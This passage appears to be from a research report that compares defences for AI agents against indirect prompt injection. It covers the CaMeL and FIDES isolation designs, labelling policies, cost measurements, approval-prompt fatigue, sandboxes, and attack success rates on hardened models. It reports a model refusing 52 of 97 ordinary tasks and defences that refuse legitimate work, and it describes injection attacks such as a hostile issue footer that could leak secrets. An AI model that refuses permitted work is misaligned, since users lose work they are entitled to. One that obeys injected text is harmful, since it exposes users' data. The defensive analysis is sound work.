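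The proposed solution, multi-CaMeL, gives each call between agents two channels. The first carries instructions, which the receiving planner reads. The interpreter rejects any instructions that depend on a tool's output. The second carries data in variables that the planner can use but not read. For example, the coordinator would write "send the summary in this variable to Julie" in the first channel and pass the summary itself through the second.

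This closes the gap but removes most of the benefit of planning late. The notification agent still writes its program at the last moment, but it works from instructions that the coordinator wrote before seeing any data. Tool results can only select among those instructions.

Peters-Gill and colleagues measured the loss on 112 tasks from AssetOpsBench, which tests agents on maintaining industrial equipment. One task asks which sensors on a particular chiller could reveal an overheating compressor. They set no policies, so none of the loss comes from policies blocking legitimate calls. Across five models, running CaMeL on each agent lowered the success rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points. For the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, the average loss was 13.4 points. Multi-CaMeL lowered the success rate by a further 3.2 points on average, and by less than one further point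 for the two strongest.

These figures give a better idea than AgentDyn of how much isolation hurts performance on professional tasks, because nobody designed the tasks to defeat a fixed plan. However, they come from only one line of work, and a language model judged the results. Most of the failures, both here and on a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, happened because the planner fixed its plan before reading the data. In some AssetOpsBench runs, an agent that couldn't find data for the requested machine or dates returned data for something similar, and the coordinator's program continued as if it had received the right data.

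The planners also needed better tool documentation. An ordinary agent can work out the structure of a tool's output by looking at it, but an isolated planner has to write the parsing code before the output arrives. Peters-Gill and colleagues therefore added a description of the output format to every tool.

On the multi-agent version of AgentDojo, attacks succeeded in 12.9% of cases without CaMeL, averaged over the five models. With CaMeL on each agent, they succeeded in 0.2%, always through boundary laundering. Multi-CaMeL stopped those attacks as well. The utility figures are harder to interpret for Fable 5, which refused 52 of the 97 tasks even without an attack.

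### When the user says to follow the text

Wang and colleagues sort context-dependent tasks into five kinds, and an isolated planner can express most of them. If the user names the tool to call next, the planner can write that call into its program. The quarantined model can copy a value from a document or find the cheapest of several offers. If the next step depends on a condition, such as the weather, the program can branch. An attacker can still falsify the value, the comparison or the condition, but the planner doesn't have to read the untrusted text.

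The fifth kind of task is harder because the user tells the agent to follow instructions in something it will read, such as a README file. In one of AgentDyn's GitHub scenarios, the user says that John has sent an email about updating a repository and asks the agent to follow the instructions in that email. The planner can't prepare a branch for every request John might make. Several of AgentDojo's banking tasks are similar, and FIDES fails them because the agent loses its permission to make payments when it reads the file. Costa and colleagues regard these failures as intended.

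A developer could treat John's emails as trusted because the user named him. The planner would then read the email and plan from it like any other request. But the user probably meant to authorize only John's changes to the code, and wouldn't expect the agent to hand over passwords if someone had hacked John's account. More narrowly, the quarantined model could turn the email into a list of proposed changes, which ordinary software shows to the user for approval. This keeps the planner isolated, but the user does some of the work the agent was supposed to save.

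Some of these tasks become possible if the developer splits them up. The maintainer who wants to reproduce a bug from a stranger's report, for example, could have one agent read the report and run its commands in a disposable sandbox with a copy of the public code but no passwords or network connection. That agent would return only whether the bug appeared. The main planner, which has permission to post comments and label issues, would never read the report. A malicious report could still produce a false answer, but it couldn't direct the planner.

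Fixing the bug is harder to divide this way because the result is new code, and code from an agent that has read a stranger's report is untrusted. The planner could submit the code as a proposed change without reading it, but someone would have to review it before adding it to the project. Many software projects already require such a review for changes that people write.

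## What isolation costs in time and money

Even when an isolated agent can do a job, it may be too slow or expensive to be worth using. Of the 41 defences that Wang and colleagues surveyed, 33 need extra computation, and 18 of those rely on another language model. In tests on AgentDojo, CaMeL took 7 to 14 times as long as an agent with no defence. Software that only checks labels before a tool runs should add far less time and expense, because it makes no extra model calls.

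### Where the extra work comes from

Planning in advance doesn't have to make an agent slower. Suppose a maintainer asks an ordinary agent to post a summary under issue 42. The agent queries its model three times: to request the issue, to write the summary and request the comment, and to report that it has finished. CaMeL could use two queries, one for the planner to write the program and one for the quarantined model to write the summary. The interpreter runs the tools without querying a model.

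The planner often has to write its program more than once. *ToolFence* (2026), which introduces a rival defence, attributes CaMeL's overhead to repeated rounds of writing code and running it in the restricted interpreter. Mistakes are likely because the planner writes code to process tool results it has never seen. Each new attempt requires another model call, which processes the planner's instructions and the tool descriptions again.

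Questions to the quarantined model add more calls. Costa and colleagues acknowledge that these calls make FIDES slower and use more tokens, and say they haven't optimised it. Its planner asks one question or calls one tool at a time, although modern models can request several tools at once. If an agent has to categorise 20 issues and each answer takes two seconds, asking all the questions together would cut the time from 40 seconds to little more than two. Costa and colleagues suggest this kind of batching as an improvement.

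Policy checks take less time when ordinary software makes the decision than when a model does. ToolFence checks most calls against fixed rules and sends only unfamiliar ones to a second model. In one test with Llama 3.3 70B, it took 1.8 times as long as an undefended agent, compared with 3.6 times as long when a model reviewed every call. Even without any model reviews, ToolFence took 1.5 times as long, probably because a model first has to turn the user's request into rules.

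Isolation can also interfere with prompt caching, which makes long agent runs affordable. At each step, an ordinary agent sends its model mostly the same text as before. *Silent and Costly* (2026) explains that if a new prompt begins with exactly the same text as an earlier one, the provider can reuse its work on that text and charge about a tenth of the normal price for it. *Don't Break the Cache* (2026) measured savings of 41% to 80% on long agent tasks with models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Framework makers increasingly design their software around this discount.

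A quarantined model benefits less from caching, because each call usually contains a new document. Withdrawing permissions can also invalidate the cache. Tool descriptions come near the start of the prompt, so if the framework deletes one halfway through a task, the provider has to process everything after it again at full price. The framework can avoid this by leaving the description in place and refusing calls to the tool.

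### Measurements of CaMeL

The most detailed figures come from *AttriGuard* (2026), in which He, Zhu and colleagues compared CaMeL and other defences with their own. They ran agents using Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B on AgentDojo and attacked them with injections that named the available tools. After excluding tasks in which the user had handed the decision to untrusted text, they had 882 attack cases. The table gives the averages per case.

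| Measure | Model | No defence | CaMeL | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time (seconds) | Gemini | 11.48 | 165.47 | 14.4 |
| Time (seconds) | Llama | 14.23 | 105.44 | 7.4 |
| Input tokens | Gemini | 11,924 | 126,572 | 10.6 |
| Input tokens | Llama | 22,770 | 89,720 | 3.9 |
| Output tokens | Gemini | 811 | 22,727 | 28.0 |
| Output tokens | Llama | 467 | 3,242 | 6.9 |

The times cover everything, including any helper models, but the token counts cover only the agent doing the user's task. He and colleagues don't specify whether those counts include CaMeL's quarantined model, so the true token totals may be higher.

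Gemini's output of 22,727 tokens is surprisingly large. CaMeL's AgentDojo programs average 52 lines, according to Foerster and colleagues, which is perhaps a thousand tokens. Most of the output must therefore be something else, such as failed attempts or the reasoning Gemini produces before it answers. Llama 3.3, which doesn't reason this way, produced a seventh as many tokens.

IPIGuard is also slow, taking 103 seconds with Gemini and 52 with Llama. Like CaMeL, it plans its tool calls in advance, but it lets the agent use read-only tools freely. AttriGuard, which doesn't isolate the planner, took 32 seconds with Gemini and 41 with Llama. It repeats each decision with a toned-down version of the untrusted text and blocks any tool call that the agent no longer makes.

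The delay also appears with other models. In *ToolFence*, CaMeL took 13 times as long as an undefended agent (81.7 seconds against 6.3) on 200 AgentDojo cases with Qwen3-max. In *AgentSys* (2026), CaMeL used 7.4 times as many tokens in total as an undefended agent (6.09 million against 0.82 million) on AgentDojo with GPT-4o-mini. All three comparisons come from researchers promoting competing defences, who had little reason to make CaMeL run efficiently.

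Speed can also be misleading, because an agent finishes sooner when it gives up on tasks. Wang and colleagues found that Progent took 79% as long as an undefended agent on their own benchmark, but only because it refused so much of the work.

### Why the estimates differ

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, by CaMeL's designers at DeepMind, reports a much smaller increase in token use, to 2.82 times the input tokens and 2.73 times the output tokens for the median AgentDojo task. The choice of model may explain part of the difference, since He and colleagues' output-token ratios differ by a factor of four between Gemini and Llama.

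The two papers also summarise their results differently, with DeepMind reporting medians and He and colleagues reporting averages. A few tasks with many retries can raise an average without affecting the median. If ten tasks originally cost the same, and nine now cost three times as much and the tenth 50 times as much, the median ratio is 3 but the total bill is 7.7 times the original. The median is therefore a better guide to what a user will usually experience, but the average is more useful for estimating what a company will pay.

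The attacks can't explain He and colleagues' higher ratios and probably lowered them, because an undefended agent that obeys an injection does the attacker's work as well as the user's. He and colleagues say this inflated the token count for undefended Gemini. In *AgentSentry* (2026), an undefended agent used an average of 13,797 tokens in attacked runs and 4,654 in runs without an attack, though the two sets of tasks were different, so the attack may account for only part of that gap. Most real tasks involve no attack, and on those CaMeL's relative cost could be even higher than He and colleagues found.

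### Ten thousand tasks a day

Suppose a company runs 10,000 tasks a day, each using the average time and tokens that He and colleagues measured with Gemini. If a task uses *I* input tokens and *O* output tokens, at prices of *p* and *q* per token, it costs *Ip* + *Oq*. Google's 2025 list price for Gemini 2.5 Flash was $0.30 per million input tokens and $2.50 per million output tokens. The table uses those prices and assumes that there is no caching, that failed tasks are not retried, and that tasks arrive evenly over 24 hours.

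| Per day | No defence | CaMeL |
|---|---|---|
| Input tokens | $36 | $380 |
| Output tokens | $20 | $568 |
| Total | $56 | $948 |
| Combined running time | 32 hours | 460 hours |
| Tasks running at any moment | 1.3 | 19 |

Isolation costs an extra $892 a day, or about $325,000 a year. Each task costs about nine cents more and takes about two and a half minutes longer. The company can still finish all the tasks in a day by running them in parallel, but each user has to wait longer for their own.

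With DeepMind's ratios, the daily bill would be only about $156. Caching would lower both bills but increase the ratio between them, because the discount applies only to input and most of CaMeL's bill is for output. Even if the provider charged a tenth of the usual price for every input token, CaMeL would cost $606 a day and the undefended agent $24.

The prices and token counts are for a 2025 model. A stronger planner might write a working program on the first attempt and avoid most retries, but it may also cost more per token.

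### Ways to make it cheaper

The simplest way to save time and money is to check labels without hiding anything from the planner, as Microsoft does in its issue-sorting example. This needs no second model, but it doesn't isolate the planner. Microsoft acknowledges that the software adds some work to every tool call, but gives no figure.

A developer who does want to hide the text can save money by using a small model to read it. Microsoft's samples use GPT-4o-mini, while *ToolFence* tested CaMeL with the same model for planning and reading, so its results don't reflect this saving. If reading makes up a quarter of the bill, a model at a tenth of the price cuts the total by 22.5%. The saving is small if most of the bill is for rewriting programs.

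Microsoft points out that hiding text from the main model can also save money by itself, because that model no longer processes long documents. An ordinary agent that opens a 20,000-token report and then queries its model ten times sends the report ten times, or 200,000 tokens. A quarantined model that answers one question about the report processes those 20,000 tokens once.

Caching removes much of this advantage. If the ordinary agent's first reading of the report is billed at full price and the nine repeats at a tenth of that, the total is the price of 38,000 uncached tokens. A quarantined model that reads the report once for each of three questions processes 60,000 tokens. Using it is still cheaper if the model is small, but not if it costs as much per token as the planner.

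AgentSys shows that hiding tool results from the main agent doesn't always reduce total token use. Its main agent specifies in advance what information it needs, and a separate worker reads each tool result and returns a short structured answer. The answer can contain free text, so the isolation is incomplete. The main agent's conversation stays short, but AgentSys still used four times as many tokens as the undefended agent on AgentDojo. The workers, the checks on their tool calls and the retries apparently used more tokens than the shorter conversation saved. The comparison might be more favorable for agents that work with long reports.

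*Think Twice Before You Act* (2026) describes a form of isolated planning that used less than half as many tokens as DRIFT or Progent on AgentDojo. However, it protects against malicious instructions in tool descriptions but not in tool results.

### Which agents can afford it

A person who reports a bug won't notice if the agent takes three minutes instead of eleven seconds to label it. A similar delay would also go unnoticed when an agent files invoices overnight or updates documentation after a code change. The extra nine cents is also small compared with the cost of labor. A maintainer paid $60 an hour costs a dollar a minute, so isolation pays for itself if it saves six seconds of checking per issue.

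Delay matters much more when someone is waiting for the next step. A customer in a support chat is unlikely to wait nearly three minutes for an answer, and a programmer who corrects a coding agent every few minutes would lose much of the agent's benefit to delays that long. Money matters most for free services with many users, where nine cents a task could exceed what the company earns from the task.

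The rival approaches take less time and money to run. Model makers train their models to resist injections before release, so developers need no extra model calls. Containment can also add very little delay. *Kernel-Layer Runtime Defense for LLM Agents Against Indirect Prompt Injection* (2026) describes Argus, which blocks dangerous actions from within the operating system. Argus takes about 21 milliseconds to attach to an agent, while a single model call takes seconds.

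The extra time and expense are therefore a good reason not to make a design like CaMeL the default for every agent. Framework makers don't usually pay for the models that developers run, but a default that made agents ten times slower would drive developers to other frameworks. Time and expense are a weaker reason to leave isolation out altogether, because an optional feature adds neither until a developer turns it on.

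Where label checks would be enough, running cost is an even weaker explanation for why frameworks rarely isolate planning. Label checks need no second model, and companies already accept bigger overheads for security. Chrome's agent has a second model review each action, and Anthropic's proxies can use a small model to inspect tool results. Label checks probably cause the longest delays when they block a legitimate action and the agent has to wait for a person to approve it. How often that happens depends on the quality of the labels and policies.

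## How much work isolation gives the developer

A developer who already has the four tools can get an unprotected issue-sorting agent running in a few lines of Python:

```python
agent = Agent(
    client=model_client,
    instructions="You sort new issues in this repository.",
    tools=[read_issue, read_file, write_file, post_comment],
)
```

Microsoft's protected version of this agent adds about twenty lines of code, which take a few minutes to type. Working out what they should contain can take much longer, because the developer has to know who could have written each piece of data and who may read it.

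### Protecting the issue-sorting agent

FIDES needs labels for the data that tools return and limits on what tools may do. Microsoft's example uses these:

| Tool | Label on the data it returns | When FIDES refuses the call |
|---|---|---|
| read_issue | Untrusted, and public or private depending on the repository | Never |
| read_file | Trusted and private | Never |
| write_file | None given | When the conversation contains untrusted text |
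| post_comment | None given | When the conversation contains private text |

The developer then decides whether to hide untrusted text from the planner and what happens when a tool call violates a policy. FIDES can block the call or ask a person to approve it. It can also run without enforcing its policies, which Microsoft suggests for existing agents. The developer reviews which actions the policies would have blocked, and turns on enforcement once they would block few enough legitimate ones.

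Even Microsoft's example labels every file private and keeps private text out of comments, though the agent has read_file so that it can quote relevant code. As a result, the agent can't quote even a public README without someone's approval. To fix this, the developer would have to label files individually, marking .env private and the published code public.

Microsoft also describes the rule for comments in two ways. According to the example's introduction, FIDES refuses to post a comment while the conversation contains untrusted text, but the code sets a limit only for private text. Under the first rule, the agent couldn't reply to a stranger's bug report after reading it. Under the second, it could reply, but the attacker's footer might influence what the agent wrote in the project's name.

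### Where labelling goes wrong

Microsoft's release post and its documentation give different defaults for whether FIDES trusts the output of a tool that the developer forgot to label. According to both, FIDES treats that output as public. If a developer added a tool that looks up the reporter's customer record and forgot to label the tool, the limit on private text wouldn't keep the record out of a public comment, even under the stricter default.

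A correct label can also block legitimate work. Once the agent reads one stranger's issue in full, it can't use write_file for the rest of the run. If a maintainer asks it to sort 20 issues and then fix a typo, it will sort the issues but be unable to fix the typo. The developer can remove the issue's text from the conversation or have a separate run fix the typo, but has to anticipate the problem. Microsoft is considering labels that apply to single messages or expire when the framework shortens the conversation.

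Hiding the issue from the planner avoids this restriction but makes mistakes harder to trace. If the agent files a crash report under "question", the developer must find out whether the planner chose the wrong category or the quarantined model left the crash out of its summary. The quarantined model answers each question once, with no follow-up.

Other parts of the framework create more work. An agent with a memory feature receives messages from earlier sessions, and someone has to decide how far to trust them. In November, Microsoft added an optional way for developers to label these messages, according to Releasebot's copy of the release notes. Some features don't work with FIDES. Since October, the framework has warned developers when tools can't support FIDES under CodeAct, which lets the model write code that calls tools.

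Developers can't skip the policies and rely on hiding alone. When Costa and colleagues turned off the policy checks, practical injections succeeded against every planner they tested, including FIDES. With the checks off, hiding and revealing text lowered utility by only 6.3% compared with a basic agent, far less than with the checks on. FIDES therefore probably failed most of its unfinished tasks because the checks refused actions, so an agent's usefulness depends heavily on how well someone writes its policies.

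### Tools from other makers

Developers can edit their own tools but not usually an MCP server that belongs to someone else. Microsoft has released an open-source gateway that sits between the agent and such servers and adds the labels. For each tool, the developer has to supply:

- an output schema, which describes the structure of the tool's results so that different parts can have different labels;
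- a Python function that works out the labels of the results from the labels of the arguments;
- a policy in a language called Rego, or one of the gateway's ready-made policies.

An agent with 33 tools, the average in AgentDyn, would need up to 99 of these pieces. The maker of a server could write them once for everyone who uses it, as GitHub has begun to do with labels for its own server. Microsoft has so far covered only selected tools in its Work IQ servers, which give agents access to email and Teams chats.

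Microsoft's sample policy for posting in a Teams channel shows the kind of work isolation gives the developer. If the conversation is trusted, the policy allows the message. If not, it gets the channel's current members from the server and checks whether they are all allowed to read the message. If they are, it allows the message. Otherwise, the user has to decide. The policy has to look up the members each time because people join and leave channels.

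Many MCP tools already carry hints that can replace some of this work. A framework could allow every call to tools that only read from a closed system, require public arguments for tools that read from the outside world, and ask the user before doing anything destructive. The developer wouldn't have to write a policy for each tool, but the rules are crude, so users would probably see more approval prompts.

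### Why the right rule is hard to write

A rule that suits one task can be wrong for another. Posting the first lines of a settings file is correct if the maintainer asked for it, but a leak if an attacker's footer prompted it. The right rule also depends on the recipient, since Priya is allowed to see sales figures that Marco is not, and on the organisation. An open-source project might let any contributor read its test logs, while a bank might restrict them to the team.

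A framework's maker can't settle such questions for everyone. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), a survey of permission systems, concludes that the correct policy depends on the user and the context, and that agents need policies for individual users as well as for whole products. *Beyond guardrails* (2026), from the business software company Red Hat, calls a design close to the dual LLM pattern very good, but says that developers have to build it into each application and that it may not be possible to build it into a platform. FIDES is a partial counterexample because Microsoft built the mechanism into a framework, though the labels and policies are still specific to each application.

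Researchers have also found this work burdensome, as *AutoDojo*'s omission of CaMeL shows. But the effort is hard to estimate in hours, because nobody appears to have published a study that times developers building the same agent with and without FIDES.

Some evidence comes from the rules that developers write for ordinary agents. Many put security rules in a file called CLAUDE.md, which Claude Code gives to its model as instructions. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026) compares these rules with Claude Code's built-in controls to see which of the rules software could enforce. It describes a problem familiar from older research on access control, that people often intend more than the system can express. A developer can easily write "never publish anything a customer told us", but a permission rule that applies to one tool at a time can't identify what a customer said. Labels could express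 this rule if someone had labelled the customers' words.

Products mostly offer simpler rules. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) examined 14 policy systems in production agents and found that nine use rules for each tool or resource, such as a list of forbidden commands. It also found four research systems in which a model drafts the policy and a person reviews it, but no production system that does this.

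Asking users to write the policies may not help either. In an experiment by Yan, reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), 113 people supervised a simulated day of agent actions. Some approved each action, some relied on a model's review, and some wrote policies in advance about which consequences they would accept. The policies blocked less overreach than either alternative, according to the summary in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026). Of the 140 rules that participants wrote, 114 told the agent to ask when the situation came up. People seem reluctant to decide in advance about cases they haven't seen. The participants weren't necessarily developers, and their policies didn't use labels, so the result is only suggestive for FIDES.

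A finished policy also needs testing. *ToolGuardian* (2026), which introduces a system of written security rules for agents, warns that a policy written this way may still be incomplete. It recommends checking that tests exercise every rule, deliberately changing rules to see whether the tests detect the changes, and having someone other than the policy's author write attack scenarios. Few developers building an agent to sort bug reports will have planned for this much testing.

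### Approval prompts as the fallback

When no rule gives a clear answer, systems usually ask the user. Microsoft's issue-sorting example turns every refusal into an approval prompt that names the tool and the label that caused the problem.

For some time, Claude Code relied mainly on prompts of this kind. Anthropic found that users approved roughly 93% of them. Most of what a coding agent requests is harmless, so even an attentive user would approve nearly all of it, and the approval rate alone doesn't prove carelessness. But Anthropic also says that people paid less attention to each prompt as they saw more of them, and that this approval fatigue appeared within weeks.

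*Options, Not Clicks* (2026) surveyed 16 people who use agents. Three said they read prompts carefully, and 13 said they chose "Always Allow" just to make prompts go away. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of problems with agents and files. In 80 of them, the agent's actions had gone through automatically, often because the user had turned on a mode that allows everything. Without such a mode, users had to answer hundreds of prompts in a session. The reports can't show how often these modes lead to harm, because people who had no trouble didn't file one.

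Many prompts also lack the information a user would need. In 31 of the reports, the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the user's files. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it allows any code in the script to run. FIDES prompts have a similar weakness. Because Microsoft's example labels every file private, the maintainer would see the same tool and label whether the comment quoted the README or the passwords in .env, and would have to read the comment to tell the difference. Microsoft acknowledges that its prompts are coarse.

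Reviewing actions one at a time can also hide their combined purpose. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) argues that an action can be acceptable on its own and still complete something the user has forbidden. A maintainer might approve copying a settings file into the documentation folder, and an hour later approve publishing that folder.

A design that turns every refusal into a prompt therefore needs very few refusals. When Nikolaou and colleagues ran CaMeL on AgentDojo, its policies blocked a legitimate task in at least 17 of 97 cases. At that rate, a company running 10,000 tasks a day would face about 1,750 prompts. If each takes someone 30 seconds, that is nearly 15 hours of work a day, or about $880 at $60 an hour. This is almost as much as the $892 estimated earlier for CaMeL's extra computing.

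The larger problem is that real attacks would be hard to spot among so many false alarms. If ten of the day's prompts came from attacks, and tired reviewers approved them at the rate Claude Code's users approve prompts, nine of the attacks would go through even though the software had stopped all ten for review.

Blocking without asking avoids this, and Microsoft recommends it for agents in production where trust is low, but each mistaken refusal then becomes a failed task. Anthropic has instead tried an automatic mode for Claude Code, in which a model decides which commands to approve. It blocks only about 0.4% of harmless commands but misses about 17% of overeager actions, so Anthropic recommends it as one layer inside a sandbox. Letting such a model review an isolated agent's refusals would bring back the reliance on a model's judgement that isolation is meant to remove.

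Experienced users of Claude Code approve actions automatically about twice as often as new users, but they also interrupt the agent more often when it goes off course. Interrupting can work for a bad edit, which the user can undo, but it comes too late if the agent has already posted a password in public.

### Sandboxes ask less of people

Anthropic took a different approach to the same fatigue in October 2025, when it added a sandbox to Claude Code. The agent can run commands freely within certain folders and reach only approved websites, and the user gets a prompt only when it tries to go further. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) reports that the sandbox cut permission prompts by 84% in the company's internal use.

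Claude Code's sandbox is quick to set up. The user types /sandbox, and on Linux may first have to install a couple of standard packages. Someone may need to adjust the lists of folders and websites, but nobody has to record who wrote each file or write a policy for each tool. The sandbox restricts only the commands that Claude runs, while MCP servers and the built-in file tools still run directly on the user's computer.

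Sandboxes are more common than isolation in these products. Claude Code has a sandbox but no quarantined reader, and LangChain offers sandboxes for Deep Agents. Microsoft's framework includes several ways to run an agent's code in a sandbox. Microsoft's service for hosting agents, which can keep users and sessions apart, is generally available, while FIDES was apparently still experimental in mid-November.

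Developers' behaviour fits a dislike of friction better than a dislike of security. They adopt sandboxes, which add protection and remove interruptions, but they also turn on modes that remove both the interruptions and the protection. *Options, Not Clicks* tests this more directly with ConLeash, a system that offers users permissions limited to a certain scope, such as one project's folder. With ConLeash, restricting the agent took no more effort than allowing everything, and participants chose limited permissions 3.5 times as often as they did with ordinary prompts.

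Sandboxes and isolation are hard to compare directly, however. Sandboxes rely on operating-system features that engineers have used for years, and they limit the harm from a model's own mistakes as well as from attacks. They also let the planner read everything, so a developer may choose a sandbox over isolation to keep an agent that can handle open-ended tasks. The 84% figure comes from Anthropic's own staff, and nobody has published a comparable figure for labels. Microsoft argues that good labels would reduce prompts too, but doesn't say by how much.

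Friction can also weaken sandboxing. Anthropic first ran all of Cowork, its agent for office work, inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer separate from the user's own. Whenever the virtual machine failed to start, Cowork was unusable. Anthropic then moved the agent loop out of the virtual machine, leaving inside only the code that the agent runs. It says this made little difference to security. Companies' security teams also complained that their software could no longer monitor what the agent was doing.

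### Who gains from a quick demo

A developer with a working prototype can show it to a manager the same day, and the framework that made this easy gains a user. Labelling data takes work early on, while the benefit is preventing an attack perhaps a year later. Microsoft's advice on skipping FIDES in prototypes reflects this. Developers can add the configuration object later without changing their tools, as promised, but in Microsoft's example the labels are in the tools' own code. A developer who adds FIDES later must therefore either edit the tools or accept the default labels.

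The person who does the work also doesn't bear the whole loss. Suppose labels and policies cost a company *E*, an attack would cause a total loss *L*, and isolation lowers the yearly chance of an attack succeeding by Δ*p*. If the company bears a share *s* of the loss, isolation pays for itself within a year only if

*s* · Δ*p* · *L* > *E*.

Suppose isolation takes 40 hours of work at $60 an hour, or $2,400, and lowers the yearly risk of a $500,000 loss by one percentage point. It then reduces the expected loss by $5,000 a year, about twice what it costs. But if the company's customers would bear two-thirds of the loss, the company saves only about $1,670 and has no financial reason to do the work that year. In the Cline incident, for example, users of the software received the unwanted program, though they had no say in how the company set up its issue-sorting agent.

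Framework makers usually bear even less of the harm from an injection, since LangChain and Microsoft both leave developers responsible for much of it. Turning isolation on by default would confuse some beginners and make some demos fail, and most of the benefit would go to other companies' customers.

This account is plausible, but there is little direct evidence for it. There appears to be no public survey of whether developers chose a framework because it was easy to start with, or whether security played any part. The way makers present their frameworks is weak evidence at best. Microsoft's framework blog published nine posts between 26 August and 25 November 2026, on subjects such as memory, vector search and connecting agents to chat services. None was mainly about FIDES, although Microsoft's engineers were fixing and extending it during that period, according to the release notes.

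Security does become important to companies later. Red Hat says that a lack of confidence in security is a main reason why many AI pilot projects never reach production. McKerchar blames failed pilots on agents too constrained to be useful. Neither gives figures, and both could be right, since a company may reject an agent as unsafe and then reject a more constrained version as useless. If Red Hat is right, a framework that made isolation easy would appeal to companies whose prototypes are stuck.

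The strongest defaults, such as GitHub's filter and Chrome's action checker, are in products whose makers would get much of the blame for a leak. That incentive may explain the stronger defaults, but these makers also know more about where their agents' data comes from, so the same protection takes them less work.

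## How much protection isolation adds to a hardened and sandboxed agent

Labels and policies take work, so a developer may reasonably ask what they add to an agent with a hardened model and a sandbox. In May 2026 Anthropic reported that attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time on a single attempt. If the issue-sorting agent uses that model and .env lies outside its sandbox, the attack in the footer will nearly always fail, and the agent can't read the passwords even when the attack succeeds.

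How much protection isolation adds depends on how often attacks actually succeed against the hardened agent, and on how much harm the agent can still do inside its sandbox.

### Attack rates on hardened models

The 0.1% comes from a benchmark by Gray Swan, a firm that tests AI models by attacking them. When attackers had 100 attempts and could adapt their wording, they succeeded 5–6% of the time.

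Training has improved quickly. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that in a Gray Swan test of Opus 4.5, an earlier model, a single strong attack succeeded 4.7% of the time, and attackers given 100 attempts succeeded 63% of the time. Attacks on rivals such as Google's Gemini 3 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.1 had success rates as high as 92%.

The table gives figures for later models. The Claude figures after 15 attempts come from The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, and the OpenAI figures come from TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*.

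| Model | Test | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan, 15 attempts | 5.5% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Gray Swan, 15 attempts | 2.8% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Gray Swan, 15 attempts | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan, 15 attempts | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI's own tests of indirect injection, average | 3.77% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | The same | 3.32% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | The same | 2.94% |

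The two companies' figures aren't comparable, because the attacks and the number of attempts differ. In OpenAI's results, direct attacks, in which the user tries to override the model's instructions, succeeded against Sol only about 0.05% of the time. Instructions hidden in emails, web pages and tool results succeeded about 75 times as often.

Both companies have released newer models since. Opus 5.5 matched or beat Opus 5 on every injection test in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), though Anthropic found it more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions. Anthropic then released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 in November (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). The Google figure is older than any of these models.

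How often attacks succeed depends as much on the setting as on the model. According to VentureBeat's *Anthropic’s browser agent got hijacked 31.5% of the time before safeguards engaged*, attackers took over Opus 4.8 in a browser on 31.5% of attempts without extra safeguards and 0.5% with Anthropic's safeguards. With the older Opus 4.6, VentureBeat reported no successes in 200 attempts at a restricted coding task. When the same model operated a graphical interface without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and at least one of 200 attempts succeeded 78.6% of the time. Safeguards lowered the latter rate to 57.1%. A developer who builds a browsing agent on a general framework may get the model without the safeguards, and should then expect rates closer to the unprotected ones.

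Opus 5 has since reached 0% across 129 browser scenarios, a large improvement. Even if those scenarios were a random sample of the ones an agent will meet, the result would still be compatible (at 95% confidence) with attackers being able to break up to 2.3% of the scenarios it will meet. Real attackers also don't choose scenarios at random. A revision to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) similarly cautions that an absence of observed failures in alignment tests doesn't establish reliability across settings.

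### A thousand attempts at 0.1%

If each attempt is independent and succeeds with probability *p*, an attacker's chance of succeeding at least once in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At a 0.1% success rate, that chance is 9.5% in 100 attempts and 63% in 1,000.

The reported figure for 100 attempts, 5–6%, is lower than 9.5%. Rounding could account for this by itself, since "roughly 0.1%" might mean 0.06%, which would give 5.8%. But the same formula also overshoots for older models, and there the gap is too wide for rounding to explain:

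| Model | One attempt | Attempts | Predicted if independent | Reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Opus 4.6, graphical interface, no safeguards | 17.8% | 200 | Nearly 100% | 78.6% |
| Opus 4.7 | About 0.1% | 100 | 9.5% | 5–6% |

The likely reason is that some scenarios are much easier to break than others. Suppose attackers have a one-in-60 chance of success on each attempt in 6% of scenarios, and can never break the rest. The average success rate on one attempt is still 0.1%. After 100 attempts it is 4.9%, close to what Anthropic reported. After 1,000 attempts it is only 6%, because attackers have by then broken nearly every scenario they can. Such differences between scenarios always make the result lower than the independent prediction, because 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ is concave in *p*.

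Based on the published figures, the chance that 1,000 attempts break one particular agent built on Opus 4.7 could be anywhere from about 6% to 63%. An attacker who learns from each failure would raise that chance.

The uncertainty matters less when attackers don't care whom they hit, because the expected number of successes is *np* whether or not the attempts are independent. Someone who posts the footer once in each of 1,000 repositories, all with issue-sorting agents that fail 0.1% of the time, can expect one success. At the same failure rate, a company that runs 10,000 tasks a day, ten of which contain attacks, can expect three or four successful attacks a year. Both examples assume that real attacks are as effective as Gray Swan's, but many will be less effective.

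If the software works as designed, an injection can't add an action to a fixed plan, however many times an attacker tries.

### Attackers who study the defence

Low attack success rates have misled researchers before. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) retested 12 published defences, most of which were originally reported to have attack success rates near zero. Some protect against injection, and others against jailbreaks, in which users try to get forbidden answers out of a model.

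Earlier tests had mostly reused a fixed list of known attacks, or run a general-purpose search with a small computing budget. Nasr and colleagues let the attacker know how the defence worked and spend heavily on beating it. They used four methods:

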